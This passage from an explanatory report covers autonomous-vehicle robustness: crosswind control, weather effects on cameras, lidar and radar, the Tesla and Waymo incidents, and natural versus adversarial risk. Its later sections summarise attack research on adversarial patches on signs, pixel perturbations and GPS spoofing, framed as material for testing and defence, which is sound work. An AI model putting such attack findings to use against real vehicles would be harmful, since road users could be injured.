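A disturbance observer reacts to the force instead of waiting for the drift. It measures the vehicle's sideways acceleration with the IMU, multiplies it by the mass, and subtracts the force that the tyres should be producing:

estimated F = m · (measured sideways acceleration) − T(front) − T(rear)

The controller then adds the steering that would cancel this force. In the example, turning the front wheels less than a tenth of a degree into the wind is enough. But an error of a tenth of a degree in the measured wheel angle would change the estimated force by about 700 newtons, more than half the force of the wind.

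The observer's wind estimate also includes any error in the tyre model. If the tyres are softer than modelled, the missing force appears in the estimate as wind. This often does no harm, because the vehicle needs a correction either way. Acceleration readings are also noisy, and the filter that smooths them adds delay. If the engineer reduces the filtering to shorten the delay, more noise reaches the steering.

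One of the two controllers that Li and colleagues designed uses measured acceleration in a similar way. They tested it in simulation with front tyres 80% stiffer than the controller assumed and rear tyres 80% softer. The car's typical distance from the path was about 3 centimetres, compared with 24 centimetres with a conventional controller. The steering chattered slightly when the controller compared its readings over a shorter interval. They also tested the controllers on a Chevrolet Bolt. The simulations varied the car's mass and tyres but not the wind, so they support the method but don't show how well it performs in gusts.

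The clearest experiments with real wind come from aircraft. Hachem, Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Robustness Using Robust Control in Aerial Robotics*, flew a small drone past a wind generator in an indoor arena. Two versions of the controller both inferred the disturbance from measured acceleration, but they differed in the feedback around it. One used ordinary proportional-derivative (PD) feedback, which responds to the error and how fast it is changing. The other used H-infinity control, which limits the worst effect that any disturbance can have. It looks for the controller with the smallest γ for which

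‖error‖ ≤ γ ‖disturbance‖

When the drone flew between waypoints in a wind of 7.2 metres per second, it strayed up to 0.4 metres from its path with H-infinity control. With PD control, it strayed up to 0.75 metres while passing directly in front of the wind generator and up to 0.9 metres on a diagonal leg of the route. While it hovered, a sudden gust of about 9 metres per second moved it 0.3 metres with H-infinity control and 1 metre with PD control.

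The researchers had tuned both versions to respond similarly in calm air, so the comparison is fair. We can't apply the distances to trucks, though, because the drone's controller ran 500 times a second and could tilt the whole aircraft against the wind, while a truck steers more slowly and relies on its tyres. The arena's motion-capture system also gave the drone a reliable position throughout.

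### Steering before the wind arrives

Feedforward uses an estimate of the wind to steer against it before the vehicle drifts. With perfect information and instant steering, it could cancel the drift. A sensor 100 metres ahead on a bridge would give a truck travelling at 30 metres per second just over three seconds' warning. Roadside sensors would suit gusts that occur at fixed places along a road, such as the end of a sound barrier.

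In *Crosswind Disturbance Compensation by Integrating Disturbance Estimation and Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Communication*, Ishihara, Minami and Ishikawa (2025) combine the two approaches. Their vehicle estimates the disturbance with an observer and adjusts the estimate using past wind information sent from the roadside. They tested the method only in numerical simulations.

Wind is difficult to counter mainly because the average wind is a poor predictor of the next gust. In *Guiding vector field-based guidance under wind disturbances applied to a tailsitter UAV* (2026), a simulated aircraft received an estimate of the average wind but no information about gusts. Its typical tracking error still grew as the wind speed rose. A wrong estimate also does harm, because the vehicle steers against a wind that isn't there. Feedback therefore has to correct the errors that remain after feedforward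 compensation for the estimated wind.

All of these methods are limited by the grip of the tyres. On a dry road, a 1,500-kilogram car has roughly ten times the grip it needs to resist a crosswind force of 1,200 newtons. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the tyres can produce less than 1,500 newtons, so the wind takes up most of the grip before the car brakes or turns. The vehicle then has to slow down or stop, however good its controller is.

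### Little public data from the road

None of the studies described here reports how far an automated vehicle moved in a measured crosswind on a public road. The LQR truck was partly simulated, a person sat at the wheel of Brandt's SUV, and the drone flew indoors. No developer appears to have published such measurements either, although Aurora sets a wind limit for its trucks.

The simulations also vary in how realistic their wind is. *CAPE* (2026), a method for comparing controllers in autonomous racing, represents a crosswind as small, independent random changes in the car's sideways speed that average zero. Real wind can push the same way for several seconds, the pattern that moved the Loughborough car most. A controller could therefore do well in this test and still drift in an ordinary crosswind.

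Thunderstorms are another gap in the research. Budaházi notes in *Road vehicle stability under crosswinds using a driving-simulator-calibrated driver controller* that most research on wind and vehicles covers moderate or large-scale winds. Thunderstorms produce short, violent local gusts that can change direction quickly. Forecasts may not locate these gusts precisely enough to keep a truck off the road in time.

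Developers could fill much of this gap with data they probably already have. An automated truck continuously records its steering, acceleration and position in the lane. With a wind probe on the roof, like the one on Brandt's SUV, it could also record which gusts moved it and how far.

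## How rain, fog, glare and dirt degrade cameras, lidar and radar

Fog changes only what a vehicle's sensors record, whereas a gust moves the vehicle itself. Bad weather can make a sensor miss a real object, detect one that isn't there, or measure the wrong distance to a real object. Cameras, lidar and radar are prone to these errors in different conditions.

### Cameras

Fog droplets scatter light from a distant car away from the camera and scatter daylight into it, so the car fades into grey. At a distance d, the car keeps this fraction of its clear-air contrast:

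e^(−σd)

Here σ measures how strongly the fog scatters light. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so σ is about 3 divided by the visibility. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps 22% of its contrast.

Low sun can be brighter than a camera's pixels can record. Beyond that limit, a pixel gives the same maximum value whether a white truck or empty sky is in front of it. Sunlight also scatters inside the lens and spreads a haze over the rest of the image. A shorter exposure keeps detail in the bright areas but loses it in the shadows.

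Dirt on the lens hides part of the view, while a water drop acts as an extra lens that blurs or shifts whatever is behind it. Spray can also cause errors in distance estimates. Software can estimate a car's distance from how low in the image its tyres meet the road. For a camera 1.5 metres above the road with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, tyres 50 metres away appear 60 pixels below the horizon. If spray hides the tyres and the software places the car's lower edge 10 pixels too high, the calculated distance is 60 metres.

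### Lidar

Lidar light has to cross the fog twice, so the energy that returns from an object falls in proportion to

e^(−2σd) / d²

By this formula, a lidar that can detect an object up to 200 metres away in clear air can detect it only up to about 48 metres away in the same fog.

Raindrops, snowflakes and the spray behind a truck reflect some of each lidar pulse back to the sensor, which records a point in mid-air. Many lidars register several echoes from each pulse, so the software can discard a faint early echo and keep a stronger one from farther away. This works in light rain but not in dense spray, which can reflect most of the pulse.

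A wet road acts partly as a mirror and returns little of the lidar's light to the sensor, so the road and its painted lines can disappear from the scan. If the reflected beam hits a car, the light returns by the same route and the lidar places a ghost image of the car below the road. Dirt on the lidar's cover blocks some beams and can reflect others, which creates false points very close to the sensor.

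### Radar

Car radar typically uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so fog hardly affects it. Raindrops are closer in size to the waves and weaken them. In heavy rain of 25 millimetres an hour, the signal loses roughly 10 decibels per kilometre. An echo from an object 100 metres away therefore loses about 2 decibels over the round trip, or a little over a third of its energy. Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so this loss shortens the radar's range by only about a tenth.

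Rain also reflects some of the signal. These unwanted echoes, called clutter, can hide the weak echo of a pedestrian or look like an object themselves. Radar waves can bounce between a metal barrier and another vehicle, and the longer path makes the vehicle appear too far away. A film of water or wet snow on the radar's cover can weaken the signal more than the rain in the air does, because both the outgoing waves and their echoes must pass through it.

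### What the errors do to braking and steering

A missed object delays braking. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a NIST study, calculate the stopping distance in metres as

s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

where s is the speed in kilometres an hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 30 miles an hour with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The second figure is pessimistic, since 0.25 is low for a road that is merely wet. But a car that needed 51 metres could not stop for an object that its lidar first detected at 48.

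A false object can make the vehicle brake unnecessarily, and a driver following closely may hit the vehicle from behind. As with spoofing alarms, a stricter threshold reduces such braking but delays the reaction to real objects. An error in measured distance can also delay braking. If the system places a stopped car 10 metres too far away, the vehicle starts braking 10 metres too late.

These conditions affect steering mainly by causing errors in lane detection and localization. If a camera system misidentifies a shiny wet seam in the asphalt, 30 centimetres from the real lane line, as the line itself, the feedback controller steers the vehicle almost 30 centimetres off its intended path. Falling snow also makes lidar map matching less certain, which gives a false satellite position more influence in the sensor fusion.

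### Tests with simulated weather

Vassilev and colleagues tested how weather affects the detection of a stop sign, mostly in the driving simulator CARLA. They used five image detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR), all trained on the same large collection of everyday photographs. For each image, they averaged the five confidence values, counting any below 0.20 as zero, and calculated how much the detectors disagreed. To pass, the average had to exceed a threshold while the car was still far enough from the sign to stop.

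Fog and low sun reduced performance the most. Performance also fell with distance, and fell further in bad weather when the sign was also partly hidden. The researchers checked the results against recordings from a real test vehicle, but only qualitatively.

Disagreement between detectors is an unreliable warning in the worst conditions. Suppose all five detectors normally report a confidence of 0.9 for a sign. If one misses the sign and reports zero, the average falls to 0.72 and the standard deviation rises from zero to 0.36. If all five miss it, both are zero. The researchers know the sign is there, but a car on the road would get the same output from a street with no sign.

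Omeiza, Somaiya and colleagues (2024), in *S-RAF*, built tests for complete driving agents, which they scored on how much of a route they finished and which traffic rules they broke. They model dirt on a camera with a mask M that equals 1 wherever dirt covers the lens:

covered image = original image × (1 − M)

The covered pixels turn black, whereas real dirt and water often blur or bend the light. The lidar formula has the same form and removes points without adding the false ones that real dirt can create. CARLA's built-in weather has also traditionally changed only the camera images, not the lidar data or tyre grip. In a simulated storm, the vehicle therefore gets a clear lidar scan that it might not get in a real one.

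Simulated weather is therefore useful for finding weak points and for comparing two versions of the same software. It is much weaker evidence of how often a vehicle will miss something in real fog. Vassilev and colleagues' detectors also detected only one kind of object, using only camera images, so their results don't show how a vehicle with lidar and radar would perform.

### The US investigation of Tesla

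The largest public inquiry into crashes in bad visibility concerns Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened it in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026 the agency had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

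The conditions included glare and airborne material such as dust. Tesla's cars have software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either missed the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

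Tesla began to change the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. By its own analysis, the new version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminates the effect of glare. Using the sensor's raw light counts could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it cannot recover detail from saturated pixels.

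The nine crashes can't be converted into a crash rate, because nobody has published how far these cars drive in fog or glare. The count is also probably too low, since Tesla told the regulator that gaps in its data prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently. The inquiry looked only for crashes in poor visibility, so it can't show that glare and fog are the worst conditions. It does confirm that the conditions that did the most damage in the NIST simulations also cause problems on real roads.

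In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles and said it would examine six more incidents. This is the last investigative step, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). The title refers to an internal Tesla document about the limits of cameras. Tesla stopped using radar starting in 2021. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for everything connected with the document. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether changes to reduce false braking made the system miss more real hazards.

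NHTSA extended Tesla's deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on the radar document and false braking (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). No recall appears to have followed yet.

### Robotaxis in floods

Waymo's robotaxis carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, yet floods repeatedly disrupted their service in 2026. On 20 April, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This appears to be the San Antonio car that was swept into a creek, as reported in TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

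Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While it worked on a permanent fix, it changed their maps and restricted where they could drive in bad weather. But on 20 May another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta, where the flooding began before the National Weather Service issued any of the alerts that Waymo monitors. A videographer for the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) was riding in a Waymo that got stuck three times, and her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. Waymo had already stopped service in San Antonio, and it then paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston.

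The problem returned in November, when several Waymo cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, as Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo suspended service across the Bay Area on 18 November, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). It paused service again five days later, this time before the forecast storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

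These events differ from the Tesla crashes because in April the sensors had detected the water. The mistake was the decision to continue, so more sensors would not necessarily have prevented it. The decision is hard because none of the three sensors reliably measures the depth of muddy water. A map with accurate road heights could help, since the car could compare them with the level of the water's surface.

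### Why several sensors fail in the same storm

A storm affects the camera, lidar and radar at once, so all three are more likely to miss the same object than they would be if their misses were independent. If the misses were independent and each sensor missed one object in a hundred, all three would miss the same object only once in a million.

In the illustrative table below, storms make up 1% of driving. Each sensor misses very little in clear weather, and radar performs best in storms.

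| | Misses in clear weather | Misses in a storm | Average over all driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.1% | 50% | 0.60% |
| Lidar | 0.1% | 40% | 0.50% |
| Radar | 0.1% | 10% | 0.20% |
| All three together | 1 in a billion | 2% | 1 in 5,000 |

In the table, all the sensors miss the same object once in 5,000 cases, and almost all of those cases occur in the storm. Multiplying the three average miss rates would give about once in 17 million, which understates the risk by a factor of more than 3,000. Even the figure of once in 5,000 is optimistic, because it is calculated as if the sensors failed independently within the storm. They are most likely to fail in the same few seconds, such as when a passing truck covers the whole vehicle in spray.

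Without radar, the camera and lidar in this example would both miss the same object once in 500 cases, ten times as often as all three sensors together. Adding a second lidar would help much less than adding radar, because the same rain would blind both lidars. The benefit of an extra sensor depends more on whether it still works when the others fail than on its average error rate.

Each miss is also more dangerous in a storm, because wet asphalt lengthens the stopping distance while the sensors' range shrinks, and wind may push the vehicle sideways. If the vehicles in the example stayed off the road in storms, the rate at which all three sensors fail together would fall to one in a billion. Waymo pauses service for this reason, but pausing only works if the company recognises the storm in time, which it failed to do in Atlanta.

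### Cleaning and self-monitoring

Cleaning systems use small wipers, jets of air or fluid, and heaters that melt ice. They remove dirt and water from a sensor's cover but can't clear fog from the air. NHTSA's letter makes a similar distinction and defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear". If one pump or fluid tank serves every sensor, a single fault can stop the cleaning of all of them.

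The vehicle therefore has to monitor how well its sensors are working. It can count saturated pixels, measure image sharpness, or look for an unusual number of lidar points close to the cover. It can also use its map. If a sign normally appears in the camera at 120 metres but today appears only at 50, the vehicle has a direct measure of how far it can see. This check works even when every detector misses the sign, because the map shows where the sign should be.

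The vehicle can then slow down until it can stop within that distance. With a detection range of 48 metres, wet asphalt and a one-second reaction time, the formula from Vassilev and colleagues gives a maximum speed of about 47 kilometres an hour (29 mph). At about 105 kilometres an hour (65 mph), the same vehicle would need just over 200 metres to stop.

Gradual changes such as thickening fog give the vehicle time to react. But a car that comes over a hill into low sun can lose most of its camera image within a second, and a monitor that averages over several seconds will react too late. In a car like a Tesla, the warning must also leave the driver enough time to look up, understand the situation and brake. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long its software takes to recognise reduced visibility and then to alert the driver.

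## How natural disturbances differ from adversarial attacks

A storm can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time, but which truck it hits, and when, is a matter of chance. An attacker can choose the truck and the time, so even if a vehicle copes with almost every storm, an attacker may still be able to make it fail at will. Engineers therefore need separate measures of risk for natural disturbances and attacks.

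### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let δ be a disturbance, such as a gust, a film of water on a lens or a false offset in a position. Let L(δ) be the harm that follows, for example how far the vehicle strays from its lane. Nature draws δ from some distribution D, so the natural risk is an average:

natural risk = E[L(δ)], with δ drawn from D

If L is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of failure. An adversary picks the most harmful disturbance from a set S of those within reach, so the risk is a maximum:

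adversarial risk = max L(δ), over all δ in S

The worst case over a set of disturbances does not depend on how likely each one is. Suppose one pattern of glare in a billion makes a camera system miss a stop sign. In ordinary driving, the probability of failure is one in a billion. An attacker who can find and reproduce the pattern can cause the failure every time, even if the pattern occurs naturally only once in a trillion.

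The maximum does depend on S. If S has no limits, every vehicle fails, because an attacker could also ram it. A claim that a vehicle is robust to attack therefore means little without a description of what the attacker can do.

The same software can differ greatly in how well it withstands random errors and deliberate attacks. Baidu's localization system, for example, withstood most random false positions but very few deliberately chosen ones.

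Research on image classifiers usually averages over naturally occurring images but assumes that an attacker chooses the worst change to each one. For example, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define adversarial robustness as the probability that an ordinary image has no error within a distance ε. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that such a measure is an average over images, not a worst-case guarantee. In driving, an attacker who can also choose the intersection will succeed more often than the average suggests.

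### Ten thousand inputs or two

The standard example of an attacker's advantage is a classifier that multiplies each of d inputs by a weight, adds up the results and reports a stop sign if the total is positive. A disturbance δ changes the total by

w·δ = ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ

Here w is the list of weights, the double bars mean length, and θ is the angle between the disturbance and the weights. An attacker lines the disturbance up with the weights, so that cos θ is 1 or −1. For a disturbance in a random direction, the average of cos²θ is 1/d, because the squared cosines of its angles to d perpendicular directions add up to 1 and all directions are equally likely. A random disturbance therefore typically changes the total by about 1/√d times as much as the worst one of the same length.

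A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If all the weights are equal in size, the attacker can change every pixel by one unit in the harmful direction, for a total effect 10,000 times that of changing one pixel. Random changes of one unit mostly cancel and leave a total of about 100 times the single-pixel effect, so the attack's effect is larger by a factor of about 100.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this relation for linear classifiers and extended it to neural networks whose boundaries between classes are not too curved. They also showed that an attacker who can use only m randomly chosen directions out of d needs a disturbance about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. With control of 1% of the directions, the factor is 10, so an attack can be mostly random and still need a far smaller disturbance than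 noise does.

The gap between random and adversarial noise depends on how often the random noise must cause an error. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerated random noise at least 15 times larger than adversarial noise. A typical random draw would have to be about 50 times larger (the square root of 2,500) to cause an error. The study's figure is lower because it set the limit where noise causes an error 1% of the time, and an occasional draw is much more harmful than a typical one.

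In an example from Ford and colleagues, the nearest error is much closer than a typical noisy image only because the image has many inputs. They consider a linear classifier that makes an error 1% of the time when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each input. Its nearest error is 0.23 away, whatever the number of inputs. In a small colour image with 3,072 inputs, the noise has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. With three inputs, the typical length is only 0.17, so the noise usually doesn't reach the error.

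A GPS offset has only two or three numbers, so the factor is 1.4 or 1.7 instead of 100. A spoofer gains little by choosing the direction of a single offset but can gain a lot by choosing a sequence. Two minutes of GPS readings at one a second contain 120 sideways offsets. If a system added them up, offsets that all push the same way would have about 11 times the effect of random ones. The advantage can be larger against a real fusion filter, because the filter may start to reject correct lidar readings.

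At any moment, wind also affects a vehicle in only a few ways, mainly through a side force and a turning effect, so a natural gust can come close to the worst gust of the same strength. Worst-case methods such as H-infinity control are therefore reasonable for wind, even though no attacker controls it.

### What an attacker can choose

The table compares natural disturbances with three kinds of attack. One makes small changes to pixels throughout the image data, and another uses a patch, which is a printed pattern that someone sticks on a sign or road.

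| | Wind, rain and fog | Small pixel changes | Patch on a sign or road | GPS spoofing aimed at the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | None | To cause a wrong output | To cause a wrong output | To cause a wrong position |
| Adaptation to defences | None | Yes | Yes, but only with a new patch | Yes, possibly during the drive |
| Timing | Chance, though forecasts help | Any image | Whenever a car passes | The attacker's choice |
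| Several sensors at once | Common | Needs access to each | Mostly cameras | Needs further attacks |
| Physical reach | A whole region | Inside the camera or computer | Cars that pass the patch | Receivers in radio range |
| Detectability | Usually obvious | Nearly invisible to people | Visible, but may look like a sticker | Often no warning |

A stop sign that the wind knocked over looks the same to a camera as one that a vandal knocked over, so Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example by the attacker's purpose rather than its appearance. Intent matters in practice because the vandal may return after the city puts the sign back up.

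Natural disturbances such as fog do not adapt to improvements in a vehicle, but attackers can. If attackers use a fixed method that ignores the vehicle's software, their attacks form a distribution, much like weather, and the developer can collect samples and train on them. If they design each attack around the current software, every defence changes the distribution and the old samples become much less useful.

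An attack can be intermittent. Sahu and colleagues disturbed the camera images of two end-to-end driving systems in simulation, either at every step or at intervals of up to eleven steps. The intermittent disturbances caused severe failures, even though they came at fixed intervals and weren't timed for when the systems were most vulnerable. In the worst case across all the tests, the driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, fell by 99%. The lidar and other sensors worked normally throughout. The tests used a single route of 1,130 metres, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they would be.

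A storm can disturb several sensors at once more easily than most attackers can, because an attacker usually needs a separate method for each sensor and has to make the false readings agree. *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes one exception, a 3D-printed object that misled a system combining camera and lidar.

Wind is not adversarial, but an attacker can time an attack to coincide with it. If strong gusts occur 1% of the time, an attack at a random moment has a 1% chance of coinciding with a gust. An attacker who watches the weather can raise that chance to almost 100%. The combined risk is then close to the maximum over both disturbances, even though the attacker controls only one of them. The same is true of fog or sensor noise that makes a fusion filter easier to spoof.

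### Pixel changes and patches on real cars

Small pixel changes are the most studied attack and probably the least practical one against a vehicle. Experiments often limit these changes to 8 steps on a scale of 255, about 3% of the brightness range. An attacker needs access to the image data inside the car to apply them directly, and someone with that access may have simpler ways to cause a crash.

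Patches need no such access. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies adversarial attacks as digital and sensor spoofing as physical, but an adversarial patch is a physical object. It leaves the sensor working correctly and exploits the software that interprets the image. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial system, which used altered speed-limit signs.

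Later tests show that such successes don't transfer reliably to other cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published methods for hiding stop signs and 25 mph signs on four production models from best-selling brands. Only 2 of 30 combinations of sign, method and car had any effect, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Yet some attacks worked every time, including one for which the original paper had reported less than 20%, so a low average across cars doesn't mean that every model is safe.

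The average is probably low partly because commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so a patch that hides a sign must work every time the car could detect it. If the car has 20 independent chances to detect a stop sign and the patch hides it 90% of the time, the patch works for the whole approach only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Memory makes fake signs more effective, because a system that detects one just 10% of the time has an 88% chance of detecting it at least once in 20 tries. Real detections are not independent, but the direction of the effect is the same. Memory should also help the car in bad weather, when one clear view of the sign between bursts of spray may be enough.

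The test covered sign recognition in ordinary cars, not robotaxis, and did not measure crashes. The researchers did not reveal which models they used. A detector's error rate alone is a poor guide to whether an attack will affect how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70% of objects but had no effect on the complete driving system. It also cites a patch on the road surface that made a lane-centring system steer out of its lane before a driver could react.

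End-to-end planners are newer targets. In *Off the Rails* (2026), patches raised the collision rate of two planners from 16.7% to 33.3% on one recorded drive. These rates equal one sixth and one third, which suggests that the drive contained few test scenes. For one of the planners, DiffusionDrive, the share of cases with an unsafely short time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. No planner left the road or drove the wrong way. The patches mainly caused frontal collisions, whereas a false position typically pushes the car sideways. Because the planners were research models, the results are a warning about future products but don't measure how current ones perform.

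### Where GPS spoofing belongs

GPS spoofing is an adversarial attack when someone aims it at the vehicle. In that case, the relevant measure is the maximum loss over the false positions the attacker can produce.

When a car picks up false GPS signals meant for drones or missiles, the spoofing is more like an environmental hazard than an attack on the car. The sender does not track the car, know its defences or benefit if it leaves the road. A developer can record how often vehicles encounter such signals and estimate a probability of failure, much as they would for fog. GPS repeaters also count as hazards rather than attacks.

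The comparison between GPS interference and weather has limits. An armed force may change its signals to defeat better drone receivers, and nearby cars then face the new signals too. Interference can also begin overnight when a conflict does, so last year's rate of interference may be a poor forecast. A developer would have to update the expected distribution of interference often and add a margin for sudden changes.

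A vehicle usually can't determine whether it is a target or a bystander, since an attacker could imitate the absurd positions that stray interference causes. The safe response to a suspect position is therefore the same in both cases. The distinction matters for estimating risk and designing tests, where an average is suitable for bystanders but not for targets.

### Does worst-case robustness cover the weather?

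Researchers disagree about whether making a classifier robust to the worst small change in its input also makes it robust to natural disturbances. Those who think it does argue that a classifier's average loss over a set S of disturbances can't exceed its maximum loss over S. If the classifier withstands every disturbance in S, it withstands any natural disturbance that falls in S.

Ford and colleagues add evidence that errors from random noise and adversarial errors share a cause. They measured how often several image classifiers failed in random noise and how far the inputs were from the nearest adversarial error. The distances were about the same as for a linear classifier with the same error rate in noise. On this view, noise sometimes pushes an input into a region of errors, and adversarial attacks find the nearest part of that same region, so shrinking it should help against both.

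The opposing argument is that S is the wrong set. Most studies let the attacker change an image only by a small amount, as measured by a mathematical norm. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product whose attackers needed to make changes too small to notice. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Wind also knocks signs down, so a car has to handle missing signs even without an attacker. Norms are also poor measures of what people notice. Moving an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change.

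That paper was mainly about security, but the objection is even stronger for weather. In fog that leaves 22% of a distant car's contrast, many pixels change by far more than 3%, and they change together. Such an image lies well outside the usual S, so the inequality between average and maximum does not apply to it.

Justin Gilmer is an author of both papers, and their claims are compatible. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training, in which a model learns from images altered to fool it, improved accuracy on images with noise or blur but reduced it on images with simulated fog or low contrast. On the most severe contrast test, accuracy was 85.7% with ordinary training and 55.3% with adversarial training. A plausible reason is that the model had learned to ignore faint differences between pixels. If a sign is 10% brighter than its background, fog can reduce the difference to about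 2%, which is within the range that the training teaches a model to ignore.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 image classifiers. Adversarial training generally improved resistance to both the worst change and random changes, but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images. Methods designed for random changes gave less protection against the worst ones. This supports the first argument, but the benchmark drew its random changes from the same small set as the attacks and did not include rain or fog.

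In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise 14 kinds of traffic sign and measured their accuracy in rain and snow. They trained some of the classifiers on images with artificial rain, generated with a model of how rain changes an image. They either added the rain at random or searched for the version that caused the most errors.

| Training images | Accuracy in the heaviest rain |
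|---|---|
| Clean images only | 57.9% |
| Clean images plus worst-case small pixel changes | 54.0% |
| Clean images plus random heavy rain | 59.2% |
| Clean images plus worst-case heavy rain | 62.8% |
| Clean images plus random milder rain | 66.1% |
| Clean images plus worst-case milder rain | 70.2% |

Protection against small pixel changes did not help in heavy rain and may have hurt slightly. Searching for the worst-case rain added about 4 points over random rain. In the heaviest snow, worst-case search made no measurable difference. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing a realistic set of disturbances, and searching for the worst one added less.

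The comparison somewhat favours the rain methods, since their artificial rain presumably resembled the rain in the test. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and many were synthetic. Even the best method got almost a third of the signs wrong, which would be unacceptable in a vehicle.

Adversarial training can also change which clues a model uses. A classifier that has mostly seen stop signs at street corners may learn to rely on the corner and then fail on a sign in an unusual place. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed this problem mathematically and tested the results on synthetic data. Adversarial changes made the model rely more on the misleading clue in some cases and less in others, depending on how closely that clue matched the right answer in training and how easy each clue was to learn. These results give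 no general rule for whether robustness transfers, so developers have to test for it.

On this evidence, worst-case training protects against random noise of a similar size but not against weather. In line with these results, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) keeps the idea of training against difficult disturbances but replaces small pixel changes with models of natural variation, which developers can learn from data if they cannot write them down.

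### What driving miles can measure

Ordinary driving is a good way to estimate natural risk because it samples from the distribution D. If a fleet drives 10 million miles without a certain kind of failure, the rate of that failure is below about 3 per 10 million miles with 95% confidence. This assumes that failures are independent and that future driving resembles the past. Miles driven in Arizona provide little evidence about driving in Minnesota snow, but driving more miles in Minnesota can provide it.

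Driving more miles does not fix the estimate for attacks, because if nobody attacked the fleet, its record contains no attacks. A very low natural error rate does not rule out successful attacks either. Gilmer and colleagues describe a synthetic dataset on which an adversary reliably found errors even when the classifier failed on fewer than one in 100 million random examples. Coauthor Ian Goodfellow adds that some attacks find errors in a region so thin that random sampling would essentially never hit it.

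A developer therefore has to hire people to attack the vehicle, with a stated budget and level of access, and permission to change their methods after seeing the defence. Their best attack gives only a lower limit on the maximum loss, because someone else may find a more damaging one. In research on image classifiers, three later studies used stronger attacks to show that a total of 18 proposed defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

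The attacks demonstrated so far are also only some of the possible ones. *SoK*, the review of how sensor attacks spread through vehicles, lists 103 possible sensor-spoofing attacks on cars, drones and other robots, of which earlier studies had demonstrated 26. A vehicle that withstands all 26 has passed a useful test, but an attacker could still try the other 77.

Some benchmarks already test natural disturbances and attacks separately. *Safety2Drive* (2025) measures how well a vehicle detects objects in simulated bad weather and, in another test, under physical attack. In the weather test, snow badly affected the camera detector in every scenario, while the lidar detector was generally less affected. Averaging the weather and attack results into one robustness score would hide whether a vehicle is vulnerable to weather or to attacks. Safety and security also have separate standards.

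A developer may still have to trade one kind of protection for the other. Suppose a new detector makes 1 percentage point more errors in normal driving but 50 points fewer under attack. If a fraction p of encounters are attacks, the new detector makes fewer errors overall only when

50p > 1 − p

which means that p must be above about 2%. In a real comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, the threshold for preferring an adversarially trained image classifier was 7.1%. Attacks on vehicles are surely much rarer than that, so a defence with such a large everyday cost would be hard to justify unless an error under attack did far more harm. But p can change quickly. Past attacks are a poor guide to its value once someone publishes a method that works, especially if thieves can profit from it.

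## Training driving policies to tolerate perturbed inputs

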